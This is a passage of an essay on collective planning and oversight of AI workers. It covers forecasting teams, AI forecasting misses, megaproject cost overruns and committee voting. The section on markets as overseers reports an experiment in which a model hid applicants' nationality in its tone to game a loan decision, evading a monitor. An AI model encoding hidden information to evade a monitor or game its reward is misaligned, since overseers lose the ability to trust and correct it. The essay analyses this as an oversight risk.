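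Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, found that working in teams helped forecasters because they could share information and question one another's reasons. Over 199 questions and more than 150,000 forecasts, teams did about 10% better than people working alone, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*. The top 2% of forecasters, whom the project called superforecasters, then worked in teams of their own. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* also found that teams beat individuals, and compared people on either side of a cut-off to separate the effect of teamwork from other causes.

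The size of the benefit is in dispute. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* re-analysed the data with a method that estimates each person's underlying ability, and questions whether teams and training improved it. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) estimated how much information each of 100 forecasters had used on one set of questions. The average was only slightly higher for members of ordinary teams (0.50) than for people working alone (0.47). Teammates also probably share much of what they know, which makes averaging their forecasts less useful.

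Choosing the right team members seems to matter more than having many. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters competed against AI systems. A team of the ten best AI systems finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A team of all 274 finished 12.08 points behind.

### Wrong in the same direction

Forecasting teams do much worse when nearly everyone starts from the same wrong assumption. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by then. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, as theory predicts, but no more accurate than extending the current trend.

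On four questions about AI benchmarks and competitions, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. The superforecasters saw a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and it did so that month. But both groups overestimated progress in green technology, expecting cheaper hydrogen and more carbon capture than there turned out to be.

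Benjamin Todd (2026) scored a further 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

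Todd expected faster progress than most and still underestimated it. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He says that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he put many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. If others reasoned the same way, surveying more of them wouldn't have helped.

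These misses are less serious than their number suggests, because they mostly come from one surprise, the pace of AI progress. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment and economic output. But people who plan for AI workers need to get the pace of progress right, because a committee that expects those workers to stay as weak as they are now will choose subgoals suited to weak workers.

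### What large projects show

Institutions plan nearly all very large projects. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares the actual and estimated costs of 11,011 government and business projects in 126 countries, measured from the final decision to build and excluding inflation.

| Type of project | Projects | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
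| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Information technology | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

About half of the projects (5,596) went over budget. Other summaries of Flyvbjerg's data give worse figures because they count different things. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* reports that 91.5% of projects exceed their budget, their schedule or both. Thought Economics' *Only 8.5% of projects meet or exceed their time and budget expectations* reports that only 0.5% meet their budget and schedule and deliver the promised benefits. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) reports that nine in ten of the very largest projects go over budget, in both the public and private sectors, with no improvement in 70 years.

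This is strong evidence that many people and many layers of approval don't produce accurate plans. The sample probably makes institutions look better than they are, since it includes only those that kept good records and shared them. But it doesn't show that individuals would plan better, because no individual builds a nuclear power station alone to compare against. An overrun is also weak evidence about whether the institution chose the right project, since a railway that costs 39% more than promised may still be better than a motorway. Some overruns come from poor building work, which is execution loss rather than poor planning.

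Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the differences to how much of a project consists of identical parts. A solar farm repeats one solar cell many times, so builders can practise and their risks stay small, while most nuclear power stations are one-offs. The comparison is rough because it includes only 41 solar projects, but it suggests that institutions learn best from work they repeat.

Cities have staged the Olympic Games repeatedly, but *Do projects learn across space and time?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2026) found an average overrun of 159% and no lasting improvement between 1960 and 2024. Each city sets up a new committee, which disbands after the Games. The International Olympic Committee is permanent, but it doesn't run the Games. Barcelona had four days of transport trouble in 1992. In Atlanta four years later, transport was so bad that two British rowers borrowed a car to get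 to their event. In Rio in 2016, athletes were stranded for hours.

A company could give its AI workers every record of its past projects, so it would forget less than an organising committee does. But Ansar and colleagues found many small improvements in the Games' routines and no change in the basic way of staging the event. The shop would make the same mistake if it kept excellent notes on its routes for ten years and never asked about the dates.

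### A market as the overseer

*MONA* suggests having a prediction market or a research team score the worker's steps, but the overseer then has to trust the forecasters. One of the paper's experiments illustrates the danger of this.

In one experiment, an AI model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this.

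Traders who had to predict the model's score might notice the tone and correctly forecast a high score. The overseer would then approve the step and reward the trick. In a related test, researchers based approval on how well a fixed copy of the model did when it finished the job, and the trick reappeared. More accurate forecasters make this worse because they are paid to predict the score, not whether anyone would object to how the model got it. A research team could at least say whether people would object, if the overseer asks and pays for an honest answer.

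A market used to approve plans also has to forecast what would happen if the shop adopted each one. This is hard. For example, if the shop would correct its dates only in a crisis, traders will expect a bad year after a correction, even though the correction helps. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts first among open problems for AI forecasters.

An organization that relies on a prediction market for human judgment may be taking AI advice without knowing it, because the forecasters may be AI. Several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, though its human forecasts date from 2024. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), the founder of a forecasting company says that his AI turned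 $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months.

### When every member asks the same AI

Members of a committee can also lose their independence by consulting the same AI. Suppose that eleven people vote between two projects, that each person alone picks the better one 60% of the time, that an AI picks it 75% of the time, and that some of the members vote as the AI suggests.

| Members who copy the AI | Majority is right | Majority is right when the AI is wrong |
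| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 80% | 48% |
| 4 | 78% | 16% |
| 6 or more | 75% | 0% |

A little copying helps, because the AI is better than any one member. But once six of the eleven members copy it, the other five can't change the result, and the committee always decides what the AI recommends. Its overall accuracy is then the same as if nobody had asked the AI, so the shop couldn't tell from the committee's record that members were copying. The committee would no longer protect the shop against an AI that is mistaken or is steering the shop.

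A committee's ideas can become more alike without any member noticing. Youngblood and colleagues report that each person's ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with another tool, and only the group's ideas became more alike. They add that if people use the same model to both propose and rank ideas, their choices become correlated as well. In one experiment, mixing different companies' models restored some of the variety. A simpler precaution is for members to write down their own views first. In *ForecastBench* (2024), superforecasters made individual forecasts and couldn't see one another's until about halfway through.

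### Is the committee worth the wait?

That exercise took 39 superforecasters nine days, with 20 questions each. Alexander says that hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars. The delay hardly matters during training, but AI workers doing real jobs may finish a step in minutes and then have to wait for the forecasters.

Suppose the shop has a perfect worker, which prevents 60 late deliveries a week by routing or 90 by correcting the dates. A manager who has both projects on the list and picks the better one 60% of the time prevents 78 on average. A committee of eleven that is right 75% of the time prevents 82.5. If it takes four weeks longer to decide and the worker waits, the shop loses about 330 prevented deliveries and makes them up at 4.5 a week, which takes 73 weeks. For a project that lasts one year, the manager should decide alone. (Where switching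 is cheap, the worker could start on the manager's choice in the meantime, but the shop can afford only one project a year.)

The result is very different if the manager has never thought of the dates and the salesperson brings them up. The shop then goes from 60 to 90 and makes up the same four weeks in 12 weeks.

Institutions can raise the planning ceiling, mostly when their members know different things and share what they know. Voting and averaging add less, and they help only if members are right more often than not and don't all rely on the same source. The shop still can't adopt the scheme that would prevent 110 late deliveries, because eleven people who can't follow a plan are little better at approving it than one. It could hire logistics experts who can follow the plan, but it would then have to trust them. Before any meeting to choose the year's project, the manager should probably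 ask the salesperson, the drivers and the warehouse separately. The dispatcher can keep approving the next day's route sheet alone.
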